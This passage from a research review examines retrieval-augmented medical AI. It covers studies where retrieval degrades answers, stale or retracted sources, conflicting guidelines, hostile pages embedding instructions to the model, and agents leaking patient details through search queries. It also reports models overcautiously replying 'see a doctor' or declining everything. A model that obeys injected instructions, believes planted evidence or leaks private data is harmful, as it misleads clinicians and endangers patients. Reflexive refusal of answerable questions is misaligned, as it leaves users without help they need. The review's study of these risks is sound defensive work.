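Nearly all of this evidence comes from prepared questions. In the scoping review of 157 health care studies described earlier, Zhao, Miao and colleagues found that 140 (89.2%) had tested their systems only offline, away from clinical work. The other 17 included a pilot or a study with users. Only two studies followed clinical use prospectively, and three reported on a system in real deployment. Of the 157 studies, 45 measured safety as a formal outcome, and only 47 measured search quality separately from answer quality. If a system in one of the other 110 did badly, readers often couldn't tell whether it had found the wrong passage or misused the right one.

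A good offline score also doesn't show what a physician will do with the answer. In the NOHARM study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Their plans were better when they could use AI, but the plans left out many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 and still scored below leading models working alone. The physicians could use commercial retrieval products only when they chose their own tools. Only some of these tools were associated with better plans, and because the physicians chose the tools themselves, the trial can't show whether retrieval was the reason.

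## When does retrieval make answers worse, and why?

In a study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B both did slightly worse with retrieval. The models answered 200 questions with and without 16 retrieved passages. Patients had put half of the questions to doctors on an online consultation service, and the other half were practice cases for the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts checked each step of retrieval separately, from the search to the final answer, and made 80,502 judgments in total.

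### Where the answers got worse

The measures are based on 1,925 "must-have" statements, nearly ten per question, which are the facts that a correct answer has to include. Human annotators had already marked them for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o extracted them from the written explanations for the exam cases. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of these statements, even partly.

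| Step | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Share of the 16 passages that were relevant | 22% | 22% |
| Search | Questions with no relevant passage at all | 31% | 31% |
| Search | Must-have statements that at least one passage supported | 33% | 33% |
| Selection | Precision: share of the cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Selection | Recall: share of the relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
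| Answer | Factuality: answers without a single false statement | 68.0% → 62.0% | 39.5% → 38.5% |
| Answer | Factuality: change in the share of true statements | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Answer | Completeness: change in answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Answer | Completeness: change in the share of must-have statements included | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

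Of the passages the search returned, 15% were relevant for exam cases, compared with 28% for patients' questions. This is probably because long cases contain too many details for the search to match.

The models then had about 3.5 relevant passages to find among the 16. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per answer. That is better than choosing at random, which would give a precision of 22%, but most of the cited passages still supported none of the essential facts. Llama often ignored the passages and supplied its own references, which made up 37.8% of its citations. The researchers couldn't verify the existence of 77.2% of those references.

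Retrieval made answers less complete because the models left out more of the must-have statements that no retrieved passage supported. Llama included 44.8% of these statements with retrieval, down from 51.3% without it, and GPT-4o included 62.1%, down from 64.2%. The models could evidently recall some of these facts unaided but left them out once they had other text to write about. When a passage supported a statement and the model cited it, inclusion rose from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama and from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o. But the passages covered only a third of the statements, so completeness fell overall.

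The drop in factuality is less certain, because the experts often disagreed about what was true. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.512 (95% confidence interval 0.372 to 0.636), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was much higher on relevance (0.757) and completeness (0.742). Kim and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are still reliable because each expert rated every model's answer to a given question. This prevents a strict rater from penalizing only one model, but it doesn't remove ordinary inconsistency, and the differences are small. GPT-4o's six-point drop is 12 answers out of 200, and Llama's one-point drop is two. The study is good evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to improve these answers, but weaker evidence that it made them less true.

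### How a passage spoils a good answer

Some of the errors are easy to trace to the retrieved passages. GPT-4o alone judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage put the upper limit at 25, a range that didn't fit the question. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the illness without retrieval, but the length of the flu season when given passages about past epidemics. When asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, Llama described a comic-book character because the search had returned text about Poison Ivy from DC Comics.

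Any reader would notice the comic-book mistake. The other two mistakes are more worrying because the retrieved passages were about the right subject but answered a slightly different question.

Text with no medical value can make models answer incorrectly. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one irrelevant sentence to each exam question, using a medical term from one of the wrong options. In one question, a boy with bloody urine joked that a novel's plot was as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated the joke as a clue and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA. Accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence, and instructing the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

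Retrieved passages are rarely so contrived, so the team also tried excerpts from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. The effect on accuracy ranged from a fall of 10.3% to a rise of 1.9%. An excerpt's search rank made no significant difference. Models that did better on the original questions were generally less affected by distracting text, which is some reason to expect the leading models of late 2026 to lose less accuracy.

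Even a correct and current source can cause this kind of error. Suppose the doctor of the 82-year-old woman on apixaban asks whether 5 mg twice daily is right for her, without mentioning atrial fibrillation. The search returns the FDA label's paragraph on treating clots in the legs and lungs, which sets the dose at 10 mg twice daily for seven days and 5 mg twice daily after that, with no reduction for age, weight or creatinine. A model that would have recalled the two-of-three rule without retrieval may now drop it and confirm 5 mg, citing section 2.1 of the label. The doctor can open the link and find that dose in section 2.1, but it is for a different disease, and the woman continues to take twice her labeled dose.

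A model could get the right dose by accident from a neighbouring paragraph of the label. For patients who have had at least six months of treatment for a clot, the label gives a dose of 2.5 mg twice daily to prevent another. A model that applied this paragraph to the woman would reach her correct dose and pass an accuracy test, even though the paragraph doesn't apply to her. The same mistake in a heavier 60-year-old with atrial fibrillation and healthy kidneys would halve the dose the patient needs.

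### When a passage replaces "I don't know"

Retrieval can make a model less likely to decline to answer, even when declining is best. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Sufficient Context* by separating retrieved text that can settle a question from text that can't. They call text sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. This test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so software can run it before a system replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

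The team then gave models general-knowledge questions with and without retrieved text.

| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of this fall is an intended effect of retrieval, since the text supplied facts that the models lacked, and overall accuracy rose. Gemini's refusal to answer anything without documents wasn't useful caution either. But when the text was insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In one of the three question sets, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text in the input makes a model more confident.

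These were not medical questions, and the models date from 2024. The closest medical evidence is the painkiller test described earlier, in which correct dosing rules made most of the models worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Most of those questions lacked a fact about the person, and the rules seem to have made the missing fact easier to overlook.

Declining whenever the text is insufficient would throw away many good answers. Models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, by drawing on their training, filling a small gap or guessing well. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A simple statistical model used both to predict whether an answer would be wrong, and the system declined when the risk passed a chosen threshold. Among the questions still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%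 for Gemini, GPT and the smaller Gemma. A hospital could set a strict threshold for doses and a looser one for background reading. Training models on examples where the right reply was "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

The check would not reliably catch the apixaban error because, by design, text can count as sufficient and still lead to a wrong answer. If the doctor's question doesn't mention atrial fibrillation, the paragraph on clots contains a plausible answer, 5 mg, and could well pass. If the question does mention it, the paragraph is clearly insufficient. Giving the reason for treatment in the question therefore helps both the search and the check.

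### Five models and ten sets of questions

Kim and colleagues' main evaluation used one search tool and two models. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) covered much more, with five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, ten question sets, four search methods and four collections. The collections were PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, doctors' replies to patients on the site HealthCareMagic, and Yahoo Answers, where members of the public answered one another's questions. Each model received the top five documents.

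Seven of the sets called for written answers. Averaged over these, the best collection raised a model's score by at most 1.18 points out of 100. The largest gain on a single set was 7.05 points, for Llama-3.1-70B on expert questions based on PubMed literature, with PubMed as the collection. Scores on other sets sometimes fell. The multiple-choice results were worse:

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval, lowest to highest of the four collections |
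|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6–72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7–81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.0–84.9% |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe the effect of retrieval as small, typically within one or two points. That holds for the written answers, but the three small models lost more than that on the multiple-choice questions with most collections.

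The scores for written answers are a poor guide to medical quality. The main measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order, allowing gaps, and scores its length relative to the two texts. If the reference is "The right dose is 2.5 mg twice daily," an answer that replaces 2.5 with 5 matches seven of the eight words and scores 0.875, although it doubles the dose. "Halve what she takes now" scores zero, even if she takes 5 mg twice daily and the answer is therefore correct. Average scores of about 13 out of 100 suggest that the measure mostly reflects phrasing.

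In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) compared giving Llama-3.1-8B a whole guideline with giving it three retrieved passages. Retrieval raised accuracy from 54% to 71% but lowered a word-overlap score from 0.34 to 0.32, so the overlap score was misleading here. Their accuracy measure was generous, since an answer could count as correct if software judged its meaning close enough to the reference, but it did give credit for paraphrase.

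Another odd result in the ten-dataset study is that Yahoo Answers did about as well as PubMed as a retrieval source in most comparisons. Either the models made little use of the retrieved passages, or the scoring wasn't sensitive enough to show the difference. Nourbakhsh and colleagues favour the first explanation, though they acknowledge that they didn't directly measure whether the models used the passages.

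One test used 100 yes/no/maybe questions about research papers, for which every search method had found adequate text. Keyword search raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 41% to 66%, but Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 38% to 35%. When the researchers added 20 unrelated documents, Llama's score fell to 26%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so both models were close to chance before retrieval, and Llama was below it with the extra documents. Distraction may not be the only cause of Llama's drop, and 20 is a large number of unrelated documents to add.

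All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the set-up had no filter or reranker to remove bad passages. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.8% on MedQA, the US licensing-exam set, but Kim and colleagues measured 67.2% for the same model on questions from the same set. Differences in prompts and samples seem unlikely to explain a 17-point gap, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The overall finding that small open models gain little from a basic search on exam questions agrees with Kim and colleagues' results.

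### One guideline and 28 questions

The earlier example of retrieval lowering two models' accuracy, on questions about antibiotics to prevent heart infection, is weaker evidence than that description suggests. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) asked models 28 true/false questions about which dental patients need antibiotics and how much. The answers came from a 2021 American Heart Association guideline, which the researchers split into 117 searchable passages. They ran each model five times.

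GPT-4o scored 78.6% both with and without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with retrieval, at 62.9% and 69.3%, but neither drop was statistically significant. When the prompt began by describing the model as an experienced dentist, Gemini did better with retrieval than without, and only Claude did worse. The scores without retrieval came from the team's previous study, so the models could have changed between the two tests.

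The scoring may also have penalized caution, because any answer that expressed uncertainty or declined counted as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often declined. Declining was the safer response if the search had missed the relevant passage, but it received the same score as a confident mistake.

Rewthamrongsris and colleagues offer two explanations that fit other evidence. The guideline lists its drug regimens and high-risk patients mainly in tables, which can be hard to search once software has converted them to plain text. The guideline is also well known, so large models had probably already learned its contents, leaving little for retrieval to add.

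*Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026), a letter about the study, adds that accuracy doesn't show whether a model withheld necessary antibiotics or gave unnecessary ones. Withholding them from someone with an artificial heart valve could be fatal, while giving them to a low-risk patient usually does much less harm. Retrieval could therefore make a model safer while lowering its accuracy, or more dangerous while raising it. The published scores can't show whether retrieval made the answers in this study safer or more dangerous.

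### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues tried two fixes that don't change the answering model. The first is a filter, a separate model that discards passages it classifies as irrelevant. Without special training, this worked badly. GPT-4o kept only 32.4% of the relevant passages, although 69.7% of the passages it kept were relevant. After training on the experts' labels, Llama-3.1-8B kept 65.7% of the relevant passages, and 59.2% of the passages it kept were relevant.

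The second repair changes the search query. The model first answers from memory, and the system then searches with that draft, which is usually closer in wording to a medical text than a patient's question is. This raised the share of passages that the trained filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%. However, a wrong draft can lead the search to evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

Neither repair helped consistently on its own, but together they did better. On MedQA, Llama scored 67.2% without retrieval, 66.0% with 16 ordinary passages and 76.2% with both repairs. With both repairs, GPT-4o gained 6.6 points on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the five exam sets, and 3.4 on MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams. It gained nothing on the three sets where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

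These gains are best cases, because the researchers tried six different numbers of passages and the headline figures come from the best of them. Most of the largest gain, 12 points for Llama on MedMCQA, came from ordinary retrieval, which raised the score from 52.8% to 62.0%. The repairs then raised it to 64.8%. All these figures are for exam questions with fixed options. The experts didn't rate written answers from the repaired system, so it isn't known whether the repairs recover the factuality and completeness lost in the main evaluation.

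*Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) handles similar-looking conditions differently, by changing the search query to avoid the passages most likely to be mistaken for the right one. For the woman on apixaban, that would mean steering the search toward passages about atrial fibrillation and away from those about leg clots.

Better search doesn't always produce better answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on a phone. On questions from Kenyan clinical cases, a new search model raised the share of retrieved passages that were useful from 27.0% to 39.6%, but the share of key facts included in the answers only rose from 12.5% to 12.6%. Without retrieval, the answers included 17.8% of the key facts. The small model that wrote the answers often replied "see a doctor" when the nurse needed to know what to do. A prompt written to stop this doubled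 the share of key facts included, from 13.9% to 27.9%.

Finding the right text in a patient's notes also doesn't ensure that the model uses it correctly. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) reports that reranking put the right passage in the top ten for 60.6% of 1,000 questions, up from 46.6%. Reranking turned 123 wrong answers into right ones, but it also turned 85 right answers into wrong ones. The model had the right passage for 606 questions and still got 222 of them wrong.

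### Gains and losses

Counting answers that change in each direction helps to explain why retrieval did so well in the trials of the previous section and so badly here. Let *a* be a model's accuracy without retrieval, *r* the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = r (1 − a) − s a

As an illustration with invented rates, suppose retrieval corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones.

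| Accuracy without retrieval | Corrected | Spoiled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 points | 1 point | +31 points |
| 60% | 16 points | 3 points | +13 points |
| 80% | 8 points | 4 points | +4 points |
| 95% | 2 points | 4.75 points | −2.75 points |

The same search and passages therefore help a mediocre model and harm an excellent one. Retrieval leaves accuracy unchanged when *a* = *r* / (*r* + *s*), which is 88.9% at these rates. Above that point it lowers accuracy, even though it is eight times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

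Real rates can be far less favourable. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a model could ask for extra paragraphs before settling its answers to 6,000 general-knowledge questions. The extra reading made 211 inexact answers exact and 83 exact answers inexact, or about 7.7% of the inexact answers and 2.6% of the exact ones. These rates put the break-even point near 75%. The rates also vary with the model and the collection. A strong model is probably harder to mislead, so its *s* should be lower than a weak model's. A collection that doesn't cover the question has an *r* close to zero and can only do harm. The Zanzibar assistant's collection covers maternal care, and retrieving from it lowered accuracy on 23,241 general medical exam questions from 53.7% to 51.9%.

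The choice of questions matters just as much. With retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B lost two to six points on exam questions in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study. When Sivakumar and colleagues asked the same model 59 questions about specific US preventive care guidelines and had it retrieve from those guidelines, its accuracy rose from 35% to 71%. Qwen2.5-7B also lost points on the exams and improved on the guideline questions, though its guideline accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%. The questions on the German cancer guideline in the previous section were similar, since many asked for details that a model was unlikely to know.

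Exam questions cover established medicine that appears many times in models' training data, so exam results understate how much retrieval can help with new guidance. When a regulator changes a dosing rule, a model trained before the change may get nearly every question about it wrong. There are then few correct answers that retrieval could turn wrong, so even a mediocre search is likely to help. For the familiar apixaban rule, by contrast, a leading model may already be above the break-even point, and the main benefit of retrieval is then a source that the doctor can check.

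Kim and colleagues suggest that developers test retrieval on a small set of their own questions before adopting it. The set should separate questions about recent guidance from those about settled knowledge, since a gain on one could offset a loss on the other in a single average. They also propose systems that search only when the model's own knowledge seems insufficient. This would protect the answers a model already gets right, but it could fail on the questions where retrieval is most useful, because a model that learned an old rule has no indication that the rule has changed.

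## What new risks do outside sources bring?

A search can return a passage that answers the doctor's question directly but is wrong for the patient. The guideline may be out of date, the journal may have retracted the paper, or another authority may disagree. The study may have enrolled a different kind of patient, or someone may have written the document to mislead. A filter for irrelevant passages won't remove these because they are on topic, and a doctor who opens the cited source will find that it supports the answer.

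### When a passage contradicts the model

A bad source does less harm if the model would answer correctly without it and keeps to that answer. *ClashEval* (2024) measured how often models do this by giving them passages with altered facts, such as drug doses. The table shows how often each model followed the passage when either the passage or the model's own answer was correct, but not both.

| Model | Followed a wrong passage over its own correct answer | Followed a correct passage over its own wrong answer |
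|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus followed wrong passages about half as often as GPT-4o but was just as likely to use correct ones. A model can therefore reject more wrong passages without using fewer correct ones.

These models are old, but newer ones can still be misled. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a non-medical test in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks it could do from trained-in knowledge, but 33.7% when it also received highly plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge. The quality of the text seems to matter a lot. In one earlier experiment, researchers only swapped a name in the passage, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. In another, the false passage was fluent and coherent, and models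 followed it 96% of the time. An old guideline is fluent, coherent and written by experts, so it is likely to be persuasive.

*Task Matters* (2025) argues that whether a model should trust the retrieved passage or its own knowledge depends on the task, so no fixed rule would work. If a doctor asks what a 2015 guideline recommended, the model should follow the passage even if the advice has changed, but it shouldn't if she asks what to prescribe today. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) points out that a model that answers correctly despite a false passage may have recognized the error or may simply have ignored what it retrieved. A model that ignores its sources will also ignore a new guideline that corrects it.

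### Superseded guidelines

Old editions of a guideline often stay online, or in a hospital's collection, after a new one appears. The two editions may share most of their wording, so a search by meaning may not rank the new one first.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules, 87 of them medical. Past medical reversals include the advice to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pump normally. The researchers first asked each model the questions without a document, then repeated the ones it got right with one line stating the old recommendation and its year.

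That line made Llama-3.1-8B wrong on 30% of the medical questions it had answered correctly without it, and Qwen2.5-7B on 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Developers often give similar instructions to prevent hallucination, so this common safeguard can make outdated sources more harmful. Even without that instruction, labelling the old advice "most current" raised Qwen's rate to 61%.

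Stronger models were vulnerable too. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers, although Ahmed and colleagues don't specify which version of the prompt it received. Each document was a single sentence, whereas a full guideline might contain other signs of its age.

The same tendency to follow a document also makes retrieval useful. When given the current recommendation instead of the old one, six open models corrected 97% to 100% of their errors and kept all their correct answers. Without any document, the 12 models in the main comparison correctly answered between 61% and 90% of the questions about recent medical reversals. A model may therefore answer many questions about changed guidance correctly on its own, and an old document could make those answers wrong.

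Adding dates helped little. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old recommendation twice, with the question dated once before and once after the recommendation was withdrawn. A model should follow the recommendation in the first case and reject it in the second. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B did this for 6 of 50 recommendations and Llama-3.1-70B for 7. A publication date alone doesn't show whether a recommendation still applies, since plenty of guidance from 2015 still does. When the prompt also stated the date on which the recommendation stopped applying, the two models answered correctly for 50 and 47. The smaller models improved much less with the end date.

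### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when serious error or misconduct makes it unreliable. Copies saved before the retraction carry no notice, so a system that searches them can cite the paper as ordinary evidence.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. These included a 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and Andrew Wakefield's 1998 *Lancet* paper, which helped start the MMR vaccine scare. They asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic and for relevant articles. Microsoft Copilot, the best tool on this measure, returned the retracted paper without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, and SciSpace, the worst, did so for 8.

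The three tools built for research did no better than the general ones. None of them handled any paper correctly across all five questions, including whether and why it had been retracted, while ChatGPT 5 did so for 8 of the 15 papers. Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools reliably, and paid versions may do better. A tool may also have left a paper out because it failed to find it, not because it detected the retraction.

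More specific questions bring up retracted work more often. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used one question for each of 93 retracted stem cell papers, asking which study had reached that paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than two-thirds of them. The questions pointed directly at the papers, so this result doesn't show how often the model would use retracted work in ordinary use. The missing warnings are more informative, because the model usually found the right paper but often didn't mention that it had been retracted.

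A model's knowledge from training is a poor safeguard against relying on retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models without web access about 161 prominent retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted.

Checking whether a source has been retracted requires no medical judgment, so software can do it. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking citations against records such as PubMed's retraction notices. That would catch a retracted trial but could miss an uncorrected review or guideline that relied on it.

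### Guidelines that disagree

Two current guidelines from respected bodies can give opposite advice. If the search returns only one, the doctor gets a confident, well-cited answer and no sign of the dispute.

Outside sources can disagree even when they assess the same trial. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system built for one such case, ME/CFS, or chronic fatigue syndrome, a long-term illness in which exertion can make symptoms worse. In 2021 NICE, which writes national guidelines for England, advised against graded exercise therapy, a programme of fixed increases in activity. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, interpreted the same trial differently and reported a short-term benefit for some patients, with low certainty.

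ARCagent searches 1,706 passages from ten sources and keeps a list of four known disputes, with each guideline's position. When a question involves one, the software compares the retrieved sources' positions. If they differ, it instructs the model to present both sides and attribute each. If they agree, it adds a note that the sources agree.

A language model scored the answers to 1,200 questions by how many of the expected points each one covered:

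| System | Questions about disputes | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 without retrieval | 87.6% | 91.1% |
| Retrieval-first version | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Full ARCagent | 92.5% | 95.3% |
| Full ARCagent without the IQWiG guideline | 90.7% | 93.3% |

The simpler retrieval-first version scored below the same model with no sources. The full system did better, but removing the dissenting IQWiG guideline lowered its score on the questions about disputes by 1.8 points. The drop was probably larger on some of these questions, because IQWiG is involved in only two of the four disputes. Without that guideline, the remaining sources on exercise therapy may all agree, and the software would then give the model a note of consensus, which could be falsely reassuring.

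It is uncertain whether the full system improves on the model alone. When three medical graduate students rated a sample of 50 question-and-answer pairs, they gave ARCagent 93.6% and Grok alone 94.1%. In the published example, Grok without retrieval correctly answered that major guidelines don't recommend graded exercise therapy, and it cited NICE. It left out only the German dissent. Some doctors would want to know about the dissent, while others might think a low-certainty finding doesn't deserve as much space as reports of harm.

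Research papers contradict one another too, but the effect on answers is harder to isolate. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on questions about medicines sold in Australia, giving them five research abstracts per question. Replacing the best-matching abstracts with the most contradictory ones reduced the answers' word overlap with the official leaflets by 4% to 20%, depending on the model. But using the least contradictory abstracts also reduced it, and the two conditions differed by only about 2% to 6%, so most of the larger drops probably came from using less relevant text. Word overlap is also a weak measure of whether medical advice is correct.

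Some disagreements arise because medical practice differs between countries. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), diagnostic thresholds, approved drugs and care pathways often vary by country, and models trained mostly on American text may default to American practice. Including a local guideline in the model's input should correct this, but the model may still follow its training.

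### Evidence from other kinds of patient

A search can return a sound study that doesn't apply to the patient. Suppose a trial finds that a blood pressure drug prevents strokes, but it enrolled only people under 75 with healthy kidneys. A doctor asks about the drug for an 82-year-old with kidney disease. The search matches the drug and the condition and returns the paragraph with the result. The age limit is in the methods section, which the software stored as a separate passage and did not retrieve. The model then recommends the drug and cites the trial accurately.

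A collection of only abstracts, like the one Javadi and colleagues used, makes this more likely, because abstracts rarely list everyone a trial excluded. The competing definitions of ME/CFS cause a similar problem within one disease, because a trial that recruited patients under one definition may have included people whom another would rule out.

This error seems to have rarely been measured directly, although the conditions for it are common. *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (2025) notes that in some specialties, high-quality evidence supports fewer than 20% of daily medical decisions. For the other decisions, a system that always cites something will often cite weaker studies or studies of somewhat different patients. A good answer would state who took part in the cited studies and how this patient differs from them.

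### False and hostile documents

Someone who wants to sell a treatment or cause harm can publish a page that looks like medical guidance and is worded to rank well in searches. They can also include instructions to the model, hoping it will follow them as if they came from its operator. One such page can affect answers about many patients, unlike a false entry in one patient's record.

Models are poor at rejecting evidence, even when it is absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from systematic reviews, along with the trials needed to answer them. In both the questions and the trials, they replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They gave nine models four possible answers: the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

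The models were more likely to choose "uncertain" for the altered questions when they answered without the trials, but when given the trials, they mostly reported the altered results as if they were real. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, every model chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often, on average, for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Larger models did no better than small ones, and neither did a model trained on medical text. One model explained away a SIM card in a trial as some kind of flat, possibly absorbable material.

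The team studied how this happens in Qwen2.5-7B by training a simple classifier to tell real treatments from everyday objects using the model's internal activity. They then tracked the word "toaster" through an altered trial report. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled the toaster as a treatment. Scattering the word through unrelated trial sentences didn't have this effect. The model's ordinary knowledge of toasters seems to have been active at first and then overridden by the text.

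Two details make these results somewhat less alarming. The models were asked what the supplied studies showed, so reporting those results was a defensible reading of the task, and the commercial models were the lighter GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lack of warnings is harder to excuse. Mo and colleagues also tried having another model flag implausible evidence first, and having the model write down its own answer before it saw the trials. In the two small models they tested, both methods improved recognition of the problem, but the models still tended to follow the evidence.

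### Defences and what they cost

Models are poor at rejecting bad documents, so it is safer to keep those documents out of the collection. A list of approved sources keeps out most hostile pages, and in the neurology study described earlier it also made answers more accurate. But such a list has limited coverage, somebody has to maintain it, and it can exclude legitimate disagreement. If a hospital approved only NICE, for example, its doctors would never be shown the German view of ME/CFS.

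An approved source can also contain material that is no longer current. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, describes OpenEvidence as retrieving from curated sources. Labenbacher and colleagues tested OpenEvidence on the subset of retracted papers it covered. It did well on topic overviews but was poor at identifying which papers had been retracted.

Version dates help with old guidelines if the system uses them when it ranks documents. Ahmed and colleagues' reranker scores each candidate like this:

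score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Similarity is the cosine score from the search. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about replacing earlier advice, and 0 otherwise. An old guideline with a similarity of 0.8 and a recency of 0.3 scores 0.55, while its replacement, with 0.7 and 0.9, scores 0.80. The formula can go wrong when the older document is better. A standard guideline with 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.70 and ranks below a brand-new commentary with 0.5 and 1.0, which scores 0.75.

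In a test with one current and two outdated documents per question, reranking reduced GPT-4o's wrong answers to the medical questions from 62.1% to 52.9%. When the dates were wrong, the reranker never selected the current document.

Recording when each recommendation stopped applying should work better, given how well the large models used that information. It also takes more effort, because one guideline can contain hundreds of recommendations that change at different times. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cancer guidelines, parts of which can change with any update. When a guideline has been updated, the system adds a note to its answer, and the doctor has to judge whether the change matters.

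Another approach is to show how strong the evidence is. In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which it calls "a complement to traditional evidence synthesis" and "a starting point". It adapts GRADE, a method that expert panels use to rate how certain a body of evidence is, and extends it to questions that no panel has reviewed (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). According to Fierce Healthcare, the process starts with a claim that can be graded and ends with a letter grade.

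A grade could keep a doctor from giving a small observational study the same weight as a large randomised trial. Evidence also gets a lower GRADE rating when the people studied differ from those in the question, so the rating could reveal some differences between the patient and the people studied, provided the question includes the relevant details. But a letter grade can make an automated judgment look more certain than it is. A guideline can also be out of date even if it cites a highly graded trial.

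Showing clinicians where sources disagree keeps the model from silently choosing a side, but the answer takes longer to read and can make a fringe view look as credible as a consensus. ARCagent also relies on a list of disputes compiled by people. Chen keeps this list in a plain text file that an expert can edit without retraining the model, but a new disagreement will go unreported until someone adds it.

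### Search queries that reveal the patient

Searching outside sources can also expose the patient's information. If a system uses the chart to write a web search, the query may send details from the chart to a company that has no role in the patient's care. Even without a name, an age, a rare disease, a recent operation and a town could be enough to identify someone. Several queries that each look harmless can together reveal the same details.

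*MosaicLeaks* (Laradji, Taslakian and Pardinas, 2026) tested whether an agent's search queries leak private information, using 1,001 research tasks that required combining private business documents with web searches. A second model saw only the agent's outside queries and tried to infer what the documents contained. Models of various families and sizes often leaked information, and instructions to protect privacy had inconsistent effects. Training an agent only to do the task well made the leakage worse, presumably because specific queries find better results.

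Training that also rewarded privacy worked much better, reducing leakage in a small Qwen model from 34.0% to 6.5% and raising its accuracy from 48.7% to 58.1%. The study used business documents, so the rates may not carry over to patients' records, but a clinical agent that writes its own searches could leak information in the same way.

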